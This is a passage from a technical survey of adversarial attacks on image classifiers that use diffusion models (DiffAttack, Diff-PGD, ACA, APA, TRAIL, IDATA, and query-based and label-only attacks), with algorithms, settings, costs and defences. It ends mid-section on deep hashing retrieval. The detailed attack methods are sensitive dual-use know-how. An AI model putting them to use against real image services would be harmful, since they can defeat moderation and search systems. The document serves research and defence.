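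The only comparable check of AdvDiff used digits. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out images that had turned into another digit. Participants flagged 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff images and 425 of 1,000 from a GAN attack. The improvement is large, but about a tenth of the AdvDiff images still failed, and results on 28 × 28 pixel images are a poor guide to results on photographs. AdvDiffuser's mask addresses drift more directly by restoring the main object at every step, but this depends on the target model locating the object correctly. Chen and colleagues support the mask with similarity scores and sample images.

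An attacker can work around drift by checking the finished images and discarding the bad ones, as Collins and colleagues point out. Drift is a more serious problem when comparing attacks, especially in transfer tests. An image that has become toilet paper counts as a successful attack on almost every classifier, because they all correctly recognise it as toilet paper and not as the original class. If 7% of images have changed class in this way, they could account for more than a sixth of the apparent successes on a model that misclassifies 40% of them.

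## Altering a photograph through its diffusion latent

Some attacks start from a real photograph, turn it partly into noise, and adjust the noisy version until the denoised picture fools a surrogate model. DiffAttack (2023) is a common baseline for this approach. Drift is hard to control in attacks that generate an image from random noise, because they have no original to stay close to.

### How DiffAttack works

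Chen and colleagues built DiffAttack on Stable Diffusion. The prompt is the name of the photograph's true class, or the surrogate's own prediction if the attacker does not know the label. The attack runs as follows:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent and apply DDIM inversion, without guidance, over the last 5 of 20 steps (the ones nearest the clean image).
2. Adjust the numbers that represent the empty prompt until denoising reproduces the photograph closely.
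3. Denoise the latent over the same 5 steps with a guidance scale of 2.5, decode it, and pass the picture to the surrogate.
4. Compute the loss, trace its gradient back to the noisy latent, and change the latent slightly to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30 iterations, then denoise and decode the final latent.

Because guidance is off in step 1 and on in step 3, denoising would not retrace the path that inversion took. Step 2, which comes from an image-editing method called null-text inversion, corrects for this.

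The 20 steps span all 1,000 noise levels, so 5 of them reach about level 250. At that level, the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues gives the photograph a weight of about 0.72 and the noise a weight of 0.69. Diffusion models determine a picture's layout in the noisiest steps and fill in the detail later, so an attack that starts at level 250 mostly changes texture and small shapes.

The algorithm does not directly limit the change to the latent. However, the optimiser (AdamW) moves each number in the latent by roughly its learning rate of 0.01 per iteration, so 30 iterations shift a number by about 0.3 at most.

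### Three losses

Each iteration reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

The attack loss, L_attack = −J(x′, y), is the usual untargeted objective on the surrogate with its sign reversed.

The transfer loss acts on the diffusion model. Cross-attention yields a map of how strongly each region of the latent matches the prompt. For an unaltered photograph of a tiger and the prompt "tiger", the map is high on the animal and low elsewhere. Chen and colleagues average the maps over all denoising steps and take the variance across positions:

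L_transfer = Var(average cross-attention map)

Suppose the picture has four regions with attention values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their variance is 0.0675. If the attack flattens them to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the variance falls to 0.0075, and it reaches zero when all four are equal. A flat map means that the diffusion model no longer links the word to any particular place. The attacker hopes that a picture that disrupts the diffusion model's attention in this way will also cause errors in classifiers the attacker has never seen. Variances of small attention values are tiny, so the weight of 10,000 doesn't show that this loss dominates.

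The structure loss keeps the picture recognisable. It uses self-attention, a layer that compares every position in the latent with every other position and so records which parts of the picture belong together. The attack keeps an unmodified copy of the inverted latent, computes self-attention maps S_fix from it, and penalises the distance from the current maps S:

L_structure = ‖S − S_fix‖²

The self-attention maps help keep the change invisible. The cross-attention loss is meant to improve transfer, and adding it made FID slightly worse, from 61.6 to 62.3. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, incorrectly describes both kinds of attention map as ways to hide the change.

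### The cost of backpropagation

Step 4 is the expensive part. The loss depends on the finished latent x₀, which depends on x₁, and so on up to x₅, the latent that the attack changes. By the chain rule,

∂L_attack/∂x₅ = ∂L_attack/∂x₀ · ∂x₀/∂x₁ · ∂x₁/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₃ · ∂x₃/∂x₄ · ∂x₄/∂x₅

Each factor after the first belongs to one denoising step, and computing it requires the intermediate values of the noise-predicting network (a U-Net) at that step. The straightforward method stores all these values, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *SCA* (2024), a later attack of the same type, reports that computing this gradient directly exhausts the memory.

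Classifier-free guidance needs two noise predictions per step, so 30 iterations of 5 steps take 300 forward passes through the U-Net, plus backpropagation through all of them. This count leaves out the inversion, the empty-prompt adjustment and the reference pass for the structure loss. MI-FGSM with its usual ten steps needs about ten forward and ten backward passes through a classifier, a much smaller network.

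On one RTX 3090 graphics card, DiffAttack took 29.9 seconds and 14.1 GB of memory for a 224 × 224 image, while MI-FGSM took 0.2 seconds and 0.3 GB. At those speeds, 1,000 images would take about 8 hours with DiffAttack and 3 minutes with MI-FGSM. Some attacks that do not use a diffusion model are also slow. PerC-AL, which limits perceived colour differences, took 44.8 seconds. DiffAttack's memory use is more unusual, since every other attack in the comparison needed less than 0.5 GB.

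### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues removed parts of DiffAttack one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table gives residual accuracy in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The ten other models average about 90% accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Version of the attack | Ten other models (mean) | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 16/255, no diffusion model | 74.5 | 0 | 69.2 |
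| Latent changes, no prompt, no transfer loss | 70.0 | not given | not given |
| Latent changes with prompt, no transfer loss | 66.5 | 10.9 | 61.6 |
| Full DiffAttack | 65.4 | 13.9 | 62.3 |

Moving from pixels to the latent lowered other models' accuracy by 4.5 points, adding the prompt lowered it by another 3.5, and adding the transfer loss lowered it by another 1.1. The attack also became weaker against its own surrogate. This pattern would be expected if working in the latent reduces overfitting, because the denoiser removes fine noise that works against only one classifier. However, the pixel attack in the first row is a plain iterative one without the momentum that makes MI-FGSM transfer much better, so the table shows what the diffusion model adds to a weak attack.

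Image quality depends mostly on how far the attack inverts the photograph. With 10 inversion steps, and without the structure loss or the empty-prompt adjustment, FID was 97.9, against 57.8 for unaltered photographs. Cutting the inversion to 5 steps lowered FID to 66.7, adding the structure loss lowered it to 63.5, and adding the empty-prompt adjustment lowered it to 62.3. These controls also weaken the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing the structural controls cut the mean accuracy of other models from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised FID from 63.9 to 96.2. Chen and colleagues reduce the inversion further for individual photographs that come out too distorted.

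They also tried two variations that made the attack less effective on other models. The first used the cross-attention map as a mask to confine the edits to the object. Image quality improved, with an FID of about 59, but accuracy on other models rose to between 73% and 77%, probably because classifiers also rely on the background. The second pushed the image towards the surrogate's next most likely classes as well as away from the true one. This fooled Inception-v3 more often but other models less often. The targeted version of AdvDiff had a similar weakness.

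### Is the diffusion model a second surrogate?

Chen and colleagues call DiffAttack an implicit ensemble, meaning that it attacks a classifier and a diffusion model at once. The transfer loss implements this idea but contributes little. Its gain of 1.1 points on 1,000 photographs amounts to 11 more errors per model on average. Seven of the ten models became less accurate, one stayed the same, and two (ViT-B and Mixer-B) became very slightly more accurate.

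Adding a real second surrogate helps much more than the transfer loss. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues added another classifier to VGG-19 and left out the transfer loss. Mean accuracy on the nine remaining models fell from 40.1% to 27.1% with ResNet-50, from 37.8% to 27.6% with the transformer Swin-B, and from 38.2% to 34.1% with the large Mixer model. Even the smallest of these drops is more than three times the drop from the transfer loss, although that was measured with a different base surrogate.

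Chen and colleagues report one result that looks more favourable. When they replaced the transfer loss with an explicit attack on CLIP, the model that matches images to text, accuracy on other models changed only from 38.2% to 37.3%. The transfer loss therefore does nearly as well as attacking CLIP and needs no extra network. But they report no result for VGG-19 without the transfer loss or the CLIP attack, so both may contribute little.

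The larger effect of the prompt could also be evidence for the claim, since a prompt brings in the diffusion model's knowledge of the object, but a simpler explanation is that removing the prompt also removes the amplification from classifier-free guidance. With an empty prompt, the two predictions used in guidance are identical, so guidance has no effect at any scale. Chen and colleagues found that larger guidance scales improved transfer and worsened the images, which they attributed to larger changes in the latent. Some of the 3.5 points may therefore come from a stronger perturbation rather than from any ability to recognise objects.

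On this evidence, the diffusion model helps mainly by restricting the attack to natural-looking changes. It adds little as a second surrogate, at least when the attack reaches it through cross-attention.

### Diff-PGD: a denoiser inside a pixel attack

A different 2023 attack uses the diffusion model purely as a filter. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, kept the pixel budget and the iterative sign step but placed a denoiser in front of the classifier. Their attack, Diff-PGD, updates the image by

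x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇J(R(x′ₖ), y)))

Here R adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then denoises it, an editing technique called SDEdit. The gradient is with respect to x′ₖ, so computing it requires backpropagating through R. The formula is I-FGSM with R added, so a change to the pixels raises the loss only if it remains after denoising.

Pixel attacks push images away from the distribution of natural photographs, which makes the noise easy to see and easy for a diffusion model to remove. Earlier attempts at natural-looking attacks added separate losses for smoothness, content and style, which were hard to balance. Diff-PGD uses a single loss because R keeps the image realistic.

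Diff-PGD's standard setting uses ε = 16/255 and ten iterations, each with 3 of 50 denoising steps. The diffusion model works on pixels and takes no prompt, so each step needs one prediction and the whole attack needs about 30, a tenth of DiffAttack's count. The attack produces two images. The first, x′, stays within the pixel budget but looks noisier. Its denoised version, R(x′), looks more natural but is not guaranteed to stay within that budget. Results for "Diff-PGD" can refer to either image.

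Xue and colleagues also found a cheap substitute for the gradient through R. They replaced the whole product of denoising factors with a constant c:

∂J/∂x′ ≈ c · ∂J/∂R(x′)

The computer then runs the denoiser only forwards and stores nothing for backpropagation. This cut running time by 50% and graphics memory by 75%, and success against the attacked classifier stayed high. Any positive value of c gives the same update, because the update keeps only the sign of the gradient. In effect, the attacker works out which pixels of the denoised picture should become brighter or darker and makes the same changes to the picture before denoising. This is a reasonable approximation because, with only 3 steps of light noise, the two pictures are nearly the same.

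The same loop can confine the attack to a chosen region of a picture. At each denoising step, the attack restores everything outside that region from the original, so that the altered region blends into its surroundings. In a physical test, Xue and colleagues optimised a patch based on a green apple, printed it, and used it to make a classifier mislabel a computer mouse. For such patches, they removed the limit on pixel changes and averaged the loss over different backgrounds, positions, sizes and lighting.

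### ACA and APA: starting from the fully inverted latent

ACA, also from 2023, inverts the photograph to the noisiest latent and optimises that. Changing this latent can alter several properties of the image at once, such as colour and texture, whereas many earlier unrestricted attacks changed only one. ACA updates the latent with momentum, much as MI-FGSM updates pixels.

Backpropagation through the whole chain would need too much memory, so ACA uses a shortcut called the skip gradient. As *SCA* explains, it comes from rearranging the formula that mixes an image with noise. If the noise z stays fixed in xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z, then

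∂x₀/∂xₜ = 1/√ᾱₜ

The shortcut treats this constant as the derivative of the entire chain. Diff-PGD uses the same approximation, but it is a much stronger assumption here. In a full chain, each noise prediction depends on the latent before it, so changing one number at the start can affect many others by the end.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, identified two problems with ACA, which several of them had helped to develop. First, the fully inverted latent reproduces the photograph almost exactly when unchanged, but a small adversarial change to it can alter the picture's content. Second, attacks that optimise similarity and success together tend to increase success by reducing similarity. Their method, APA, handles the two goals in separate stages.

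In the first stage, APA fine-tunes the diffusion model on the single photograph it will attack, as Zhang and colleagues had done. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, with the standard noise-prediction loss. The model then produces an image close to the photograph even from a disturbed latent.

In the second stage, APA inverts the photograph and runs MI-FGSM on the resulting latent. The attack takes ten steps of size 0.04 and bounds the change in the latent instead of the pixels, keeping each latent value within 0.4 of its starting value.

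APA adds two techniques to counter overfitting and imprecise gradients. First, during the last ten denoising steps, it applies classifier guidance to an estimate of the clean image. It blends this estimate with the original photograph, giving the photograph the most weight where the estimate is least reliable. Second, it averages the surrogate's gradient over the chain's intermediate estimates as well as the finished picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the skip gradient, the two techniques together raised the success rate on unseen models from 48% to 75%.

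To test the two-stage design, Jiang and colleagues replaced the first stage with a penalty on distance from the original image, as part of a single weighted loss. A stronger penalty made the images more similar to the originals but the attack less successful. The two-stage version gave a better combination of similarity and attack success. DiffAttack's weighted sum involves the same kind of trade-off.

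APA can also use gradient checkpointing, which gives the true gradient and so is more accurate than the skip gradient. Checkpointing stores only some intermediate values and recomputes the rest during backpropagation, which saves memory but takes more time. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, mean success on unseen models was 88% with checkpointing and 75% with the skip gradient. Gradient accuracy may not explain the whole gap, because the skip-gradient version inverted the photograph over 50 steps and the checkpointed version over only 10.

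An attack can also optimise the prompt embedding and leave the latent alone. When Jiang and colleagues did this, LPIPS improved from 0.23 to 0.09, but success on unseen models dropped from 88% to 62%. In DiffAttack, changing the prompt instead of the latent improved FID from 62.3 to 58.8 but also made transfer much weaker. The prompt offers less control over small regions because it affects the whole picture at once. *SCA* advises against changing the prompt on the grounds that this endangers the picture's meaning, but the image scores improved in both experiments, so weak transfer is the better-supported reason to prefer the latent.

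### TRAIL: changing the diffusion model's weights

DiffAttack and ACA leave the diffusion model unchanged. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAIL* that this weakens the attacks. A pretrained model has learned to produce natural photographs, but an adversarial example also needs features that mislead classifiers, and denoising may remove some of them.

Like Zhang and colleagues, they treat a penalty on perturbation size as an assumed probability distribution, and use this to explain why pixel attacks transfer poorly. Such a distribution contains no information about what images look like, so all the structure in the perturbation must come from the surrogate. A generative model provides that information.

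TRAIL then fine-tunes the U-Net for each photograph. Over 100 iterations, it changes the network's weights to reduce

α · L_adv + β · L_dis

where L_adv is the same as DiffAttack's attack loss and L_dis measures the pixel difference from the original. Afterwards, it adds random noise to the photograph's latent and denoises it with the adapted network, using gradient guidance at every step. It needs no DDIM inversion. APA also fine-tunes the model on one photograph, but only to preserve the picture, whereas TRAIL trains the attack into the weights as well.

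Backpropagating through every sampling step would again take a lot of memory, and the random noise in each step would make the gradients unstable. TRAIL therefore picks a random point in the chain and denoises down to it without storing anything for backpropagation. It then estimates the clean image in one jump, using the formula for x̂₀, and backpropagates through that single prediction, so memory use doesn't depend on the length of the chain. The estimate is less accurate when the chosen point is noisy, but TRAIL adds little noise.

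Xue and colleagues compare TRAIL with other complete attacks and vary the amount of added noise. Neither test separates the effect of the new weights from the effect of the guidance, which resembles AdvDiff's. The main support for changing the weights is therefore the argument about distributions.

### IDATA: an invertible denoising chain

In August 2026, Pan, Chen and colleagues returned to optimising the latent in *IDATA*, but replaced the denoising chain with one that can be reversed exactly. During backpropagation, the computer can recover each step's input from its output, so it does not have to store the intermediate values.

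Ordinary DDIM inversion is only approximate, so IDATA uses two copies of the latent, x and y, and updates them in turn:

u = a · x + b · ε_θ(y)

v = a · y + b · ε_θ(u)

The noise schedule determines a and b. Reversing the step recovers x and y from u and v. Since u is known, so is ε_θ(u), which gives y = (v − b · ε_θ(u)) / a. Knowing y then gives x = (u − b · ε_θ(y)) / a.

For example, let a = 1 and b = −0.1, and let the network square its input. From x = 1 and y = 2, the step gives u = 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 and v = 2 − 0.1 × 0.36 = 1.964. Reversing the step recovers y = 1.964 + 0.036 = 2 and x = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 exactly.

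After each update, IDATA mixes a little of each copy into the other, and this step is also reversible. The scheme derives from EDICT, an earlier method for reconstructing photographs exactly. In an ablation, it reduced peak memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB without weakening the attack. Only the smaller amount would fit on the 24 GB card that Chen and colleagues used for DiffAttack.

IDATA saves memory rather than time. It runs 20 iterations of 20 steps with one prediction for each of two copies, or 800 forward passes, and then evaluates the network again while rebuilding the steps. The memory saving is also smaller relative to APA than to DiffAttack. Checkpointing can store only the latents between steps, a few thousand numbers each for a 224 × 224 image, and recompute the rest. Exact inversion also avoids the reconstruction error of ordinary DDIM inversion.

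IDATA also changes only the low-frequency part of the latent. A wavelet transform splits each 2 × 2 block into its average and three differences, and the attack alters only the average. For example, it might turn a block containing 4, 6, 8 and 2 into 5, 7, 9 and 3, which keeps the differences between the values the same. Pan and colleagues expected these changes to look smoother and transfer better between models, because different models respond more similarly to a picture's broad structure than to its fine detail.

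Their ablation confirms only the first of these expectations. Adding the restriction to the invertible chain improved LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138 but lowered mean attack success from 67.3% to 65.0%. Adding it without the invertible chain also improved LPIPS and lowered success. The restriction might still help at a fixed level of visible change, since smoother changes can be larger without being more visible, but the ablation does not test this.

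### How much noise the attack should add

These attacks differ greatly in how far they move the photograph towards noise before denoising it. The table gives the standard settings.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Denoising steps in the attack | How the gradient gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-PGD | Pixels, within a budget | 3 of 50 | Full backpropagation, or a constant |
| DiffAttack | Latent | 5 of 20 | Full backpropagation |
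| ACA | Latent | All | A constant |
| APA | Latent, or prompt | 50 with a constant, 10 with checkpointing | A constant, or checkpointing |
| TRAIL | U-Net weights | 8 of 80 | A single predicted step |
| IDATA | Low-frequency part of the latent | 20 of 50 | Exact reconstruction of each step |

More noise gives the attack more freedom but makes the photograph harder to preserve. When the TRAIL team increased the noise from 2 to 10 steps, the attack's success rate rose and similarity to the original fell. They also proved an upper bound on the distance between the original and denoised latents, and this bound grows with the noise level. The bound limits how far the latent can move but does not show that it moves that far, so the experiment is better evidence that more noise changes the image more. ACA, which takes the image all the way to noise, alters it more than DiffAttack does. With ResNet-50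 as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.378 for ACA, against 0.137 for DiffAttack.

Raw success rates favour attacks that add more noise, unless the comparison also fixes image quality. Pan and colleagues did this by requiring an LPIPS of at most 0.14. Under that limit, IDATA transferred best with 20 steps. Fewer steps were less effective, and 24 exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues found that APA with checkpointing worked best with only 10 steps, and they attribute the decline beyond that to errors that build up in long gradient chains. The best number of steps seems to depend on the method, including how it preserves the image.

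*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes the photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, changes the clean latent along the surrogate's gradient, and decodes the result. It adds no noise and uses no denoiser, so the gradient only has to pass through the decoder rather than a chain of denoising steps. It also averages the gradient over transformed copies of the picture and periodically smooths the latent.

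This design exposes a gap in the DiffAttack ablation. The version without a diffusion model changed pixels directly, so it lacked the encoder and decoder as well as the denoiser. Some of the improvement that Chen and colleagues attribute to diffusion may therefore come from the compressed latent space alone. Running DiffAttack without denoising steps would separate the two effects, but the transfer and structure losses would have to be dropped because they rely on the denoiser's attention maps.

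## Querying the target model during denoising

DiffAttack and its successors compute their gradient on a surrogate model. An attacker without a surrogate can query the target model instead, if it returns probabilities along with its labels. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues (not the DiffAttack team) published an attack that uses those probabilities to estimate the gradient during denoising.

### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

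The attack borrows DiffAttack's setup and runs as follows:

1. Invert the photograph over the last 5 of 20 steps and adjust the empty prompt, as in DiffAttack.
2. Make small random changes to the current latent, decode each version, submit it to the target model and record the probabilities.
3. Estimate the gradient from these probabilities and move the latent along it, changing each number by at most 0.1.
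4. Take one denoising step and return to step 2. After the last denoising step, run steps 2 and 3 once more and decode the result.

White-box guidance adds the true gradient to the mean of each step, and here an estimate takes its place. The attacker wants to raise S(x) = log p(y\* | x), where y\* is whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. The most successful estimator was

ĝ = (1/qη) · Σₖ (S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)) · uₖ

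Each uₖ is a set of Gaussian random numbers, one for every number in the latent. The trial size η is 0.05, and the number of trials q is 30. Suppose S(x) is −5.00. One trial has +0.8 for a given number in the latent and raises S to −4.98, so it contributes (0.02/0.05) × 0.8 = 0.32. Another has −0.5 for the same number and lowers S to −5.01, so it contributes (−0.01/0.05) × (−0.5) = 0.10. Both contributions are positive, so the attack increases that number. It uses only the sign of the estimate and moves every number by 0.05.

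This estimator comes from ZOsignSGD. The closely related NES compares x + ηu with x − ηu instead of with x. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used NES to attack classifiers in pixel space.

The attack updates the inverted latent and the latent produced by each of the five denoising steps, six in total. It therefore uses at most 6 × 60 = 360 queries per image when each latent is limited to 60 queries, or 720 when the limit is 120. The actual number can be lower because each update stops as soon as the target model misclassifies the decoded image.

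The attack does not need to pass gradients back through the diffusion model. After inversion, it needs 10 noise predictions, compared with 300 for DiffAttack. On the same graphics card, it took 10.3 seconds per image with 360 queries and 12.2 seconds with 720, while DiffAttack took 18.3 seconds. Querying a remote target model would add network delays.

Chen and colleagues also tried making all the queries on the inverted latent and running the remaining denoising steps for every trial. This took 4.5 to 4.9 times as long for similar accuracy and FID, so alternating between queries and denoising mainly saves time. However, alternating means the target model receives decoded latents that still contain noise, which makes its probabilities less reliable. The last update avoids this problem because it acts on the finished latent, and no later denoising can undo it.

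Chen and colleagues describe their method as the first to combine score-based attacks with reverse diffusion. However, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) had already used queries to estimate an attack direction at DDIM latents. It attacked a robot's control model by altering a patch in the scene.

### Why dense updates win

The tests used the same 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers as DiffAttack's. The classifiers' mean accuracy was 89.4% before any attack. Chen and colleagues adapted six query attacks to the latent. The table gives residual accuracy in percent, averaged over the classifiers.

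| Query attack | What it changes in one trial | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | Every number, at random | 21.3 | 12.1 |
| NES | Every number, at random | 24.2 | 12.6 |
| SignHunter | Every number, with signs flipped in blocks | 22.5 | 14.3 |
| Bandits | Every number, around a running estimate | 26.6 | 16.7 |
| Square | A square window | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| SimBA | One number | 79.6 | 70.8 |

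A rough calculation explains the gap between the top and bottom rows. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the latent has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 numbers. If the gradient is spread fairly evenly over them, an estimate from 30 random trials has the right sign for about 53% of the numbers. The attack moves all 3,136 numbers by 0.05 each, so right moves outnumber wrong ones by about 190. SimBA tests one number at a time, so 30 queries give it at most 30 useful moves of 0.1, or about a third as much net movement. FGSM also relies on many small changes adding up.

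At 720 queries, SimBA had changed the images so little that they were the closest to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.079 against 0.107 for ZOsignSGD. Its disadvantage might shrink with a much larger query budget.

With 720 queries, ZOsignSGD reduced accuracy to 4.5% on the large Mixer model and 22.4% on ConvNeXt and Swin-B. FID was 59.6, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. Repeating the attack with three random seeds changed average accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

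Chen and colleagues did not run the six attacks on pixels, so their tests do not show how much the diffusion model contributes. The pixel attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries, but its task was harder because it had to produce one chosen label within a pixel budget.

### Guidance from a wrong class or an altered prompt

Denoising with the true class as the prompt works against the attack, because each step pulls the latent back towards ordinary pictures of that class. Chen and colleagues tested two ways to change the prompt's influence.

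Adaptive-target guidance adds a pull towards the runner-up, the wrong class that the target model currently rates highest. With c\* as the prompt for that class, the noise prediction gains the term

s · (ε_θ(xₜ, t, c\*) − ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅))

The diffusion model supplies the direction. The attacker spends one extra query per denoising step to find the runner-up. This raises the maximum number of queries from 360 to 365, or from 720 to 725.

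Target-search guidance keeps the prompt close to the true class. It makes 60 small random changes to the prompt's embedding, estimates which direction raises S, and moves the embedding one small step in that direction. Including the query for the unchanged prompt, this takes 61 queries per denoising step, or 305 over five steps. The 360 queries for the latents bring the total to 665.

The table shows what each option did for ZOsignSGD.

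| Guidance | Maximum queries | Mean residual accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Runner-up, s = 1.5 | 365 | 14.6 | 62.8 |
| Runner-up, s = 2.5 | 365 | 11.7 | 67.5 |
| Prompt search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| None | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Runner-up, s = 1.5 | 725 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
| Runner-up, s = 2.5 | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

With runner-up guidance at s = 2.5, attacks achieve slightly more in 365 queries than they do in 720 without it. The guidance also lowers image quality, raising FID across the six attacks by 2.1 to 4.5 points at s = 1.5 and by 5.4 to 9.3 at s = 2.5. Guidance without latent updates left ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy, so it is useful only as a supplement to an attack.

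It also brings back the problem of drift. The runner-up class often resembles the true one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can add the runner-up's features to the picture. They did not check for this with human judges, so part of the drop from 12.1% to 6.1% may come from pictures that have changed class.

Prompt search raised FID by at most 0.7, but the best attack did better when it used a similar number of queries on the latents instead. Accuracy was then 12.1%, compared with 15.4% with prompt search, and FID was slightly better, in about half the time. NES and Bandits also did better with more latent queries. The other three attacks did better with prompt search, most clearly SimBA, which reduced accuracy to 55.0% with 665 queries, compared with 70.8% when it used 720 queries on the latents.

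### When the target model returns only a label

Researchers used queries to search the latent spaces of generative models well before they used diffusion. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack that encodes an image into a GAN's latent space, tries random latents at increasing distances, and keeps the nearest one that changes the label. *AdvFlow* (2020) ran NES in the latent space of a normalizing flow, an exactly invertible generative model. Software testers use similar searches to find a classifier's weak points. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) guides a GAN with the classifier's confidence scores, and *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of GAN latents.

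Latent-HSJA needs only the target model's labels. It builds on *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), a pixel attack that estimates a gradient direction at the decision boundary, the border between images that receive different labels. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) moved that search into the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN for faces. The attack starts from a photograph of a different person, which the target model already labels as the wrong identity. It then moves the latent towards the original face and rejects any move after which the model no longer gives the wrong label.

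Latent-HSJA reached an LPIPS of 0.119 after 1,000 queries to a model that recognised 307 people, while the pixel version reached 0.287. By 20,000 queries, the pixel version had the lower LPIPS, at 0.029 against 0.049. The comparison favours Latent-HSJA because Na and colleagues measured its images against the GAN's reconstruction of the face instead of the photograph, so its scores leave out the reconstruction error.

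Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to the DDIM-inverted latent and tested it on ResNet-50. With 360 queries, the classifier's accuracy was 37.9% under Latent-HSJA and 20.8% under ZOsignSGD. Accuracy under Latent-HSJA rose to 45.2% with 7,200 queries, while ZOsignSGD lowered it to 10.3% with only 720.

Latent-HSJA gets worse with more queries because saving its image as an 8-bit file rounds the pixel values. The search keeps the image on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and extra queries bring it closer to the original and leave it very near the boundary. The search uses fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit image stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving the image rounds 120.4 to 120, for example, and thousands of such changes can be enough to move it back across the boundary.

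An attacker could avoid this by rounding each trial image before submitting it, so the accuracy gap partly reflects a missing step in the test. Image quality is better evidence for ZOsignSGD. At 360 queries, its FID on ResNet-50 was 59.6, compared with 67.5 for Latent-HSJA. Its average LPIPS over the eleven models was 0.108, compared with 0.212 for Latent-HSJA.

Later label-only attacks are stronger. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search the latent space of an autoencoder and add only the difference between two reconstructions to the photograph:

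x′ = x + G(z′) − G(z)

Here G is the decoder, z the original latent and z′ the altered one. If a pixel is 120 in the photograph, 117 in the plain reconstruction and 119 in the altered one, the result is 120 + (119 − 117) = 122. The reconstruction error of 3 largely cancels out. On the identity task, LPIPS after 10,000 queries was 0.003, against 0.053 for Latent-HSJA.

AdvDiffEdit, the attack in Wang and Cullina's *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026), adds random noise to a photograph's latent, estimates the clean picture in one step and submits it to the target model. When a picture changes the label, the attack adjusts the noise to bring the picture closer to the original, then denoises fully. If full denoising undoes the misclassification, the attack tries again. With about 1,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 with 96.8% of its images, counted after the images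 were saved, at an FID of 68.2. The pixel version of HopSkipJumpAttack reached 92.0% with 5,000 queries, at an FID of 115.0.

AdvDiffEdit has to change the photograph more than attacks that follow a gradient. When Wang and Cullina capped the noise at 40% of the schedule, the success rate fell to 35.5%, and reaching 97.3% required a cap of 60%. DiffAttack and the ZOsignSGD attack start at about 25% of the schedule.

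### What query access is worth

A query attacker has more information than a transfer attacker, because it can use up to 720 answers from the target model to learn where that model's decision boundary lies. The 12.1% accuracy left by the query attack is therefore not directly comparable with the 17.7% left by APA with checkpointing, the strongest transfer attack in the same tests. A fairer comparison would let the transfer attacker submit several candidates and keep whichever one works. The query attack also makes a separate image for each target model, while a single transfer image may fool many models.

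Hiding the probabilities would block the ZOsignSGD attack in its present form. Showing probabilities for only the top few classes would not block it, because the attack needs only the runner-up's probability. Rounding the probabilities coarsely might help, since each trial changes them very little.

An attacker who sees only labels learns much less from each query. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a label usually changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so most queries away from the boundary provide no information. In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median number of queries for a targeted attack rose from 11,550 with all probabilities to 49,624 with only the top class's probability, and to 2.7 million with only its label. AdvDiffEdit's 1,000 queries, for the easier untargeted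 task, show that hiding probabilities no longer hinders attackers much.

A strict query limit would be more effective. The unguided ZOsignSGD attack reduced accuracy, averaged over ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, to 53.9% with 180 queries, 22.4% with 360 and 7.4% with 1,440. Price is unlikely to limit queries this way, because 720 queries would cost only $1.73 at the rate one commercial service charged in 2018 ($2.40 per thousand). The model's owner could instead look for hundreds of near-identical submissions.

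Attackers are also learning to use fewer queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) aims for budgets below 1,000 queries, even for targeted attacks in which the attacker sees only labels. The ray-search paper uses a surrogate's gradient to improve the estimate from queries, which Chen and colleagues did not test in the diffusion latent.

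## Deep hashing retrieval and the attacks on it before diffusion models

A targeted attack on an image search engine alters the query image so that the top results belong to a category the attacker chose. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who searches with an altered cartoon and gets violent images. They attacked deep hashing, a widely used search method that represents each image as a short string of bits.

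### How deep hashing searches images

A neural network f turns an image x into K numbers, usually between 16 and 64 of them. The hash code keeps only their signs:

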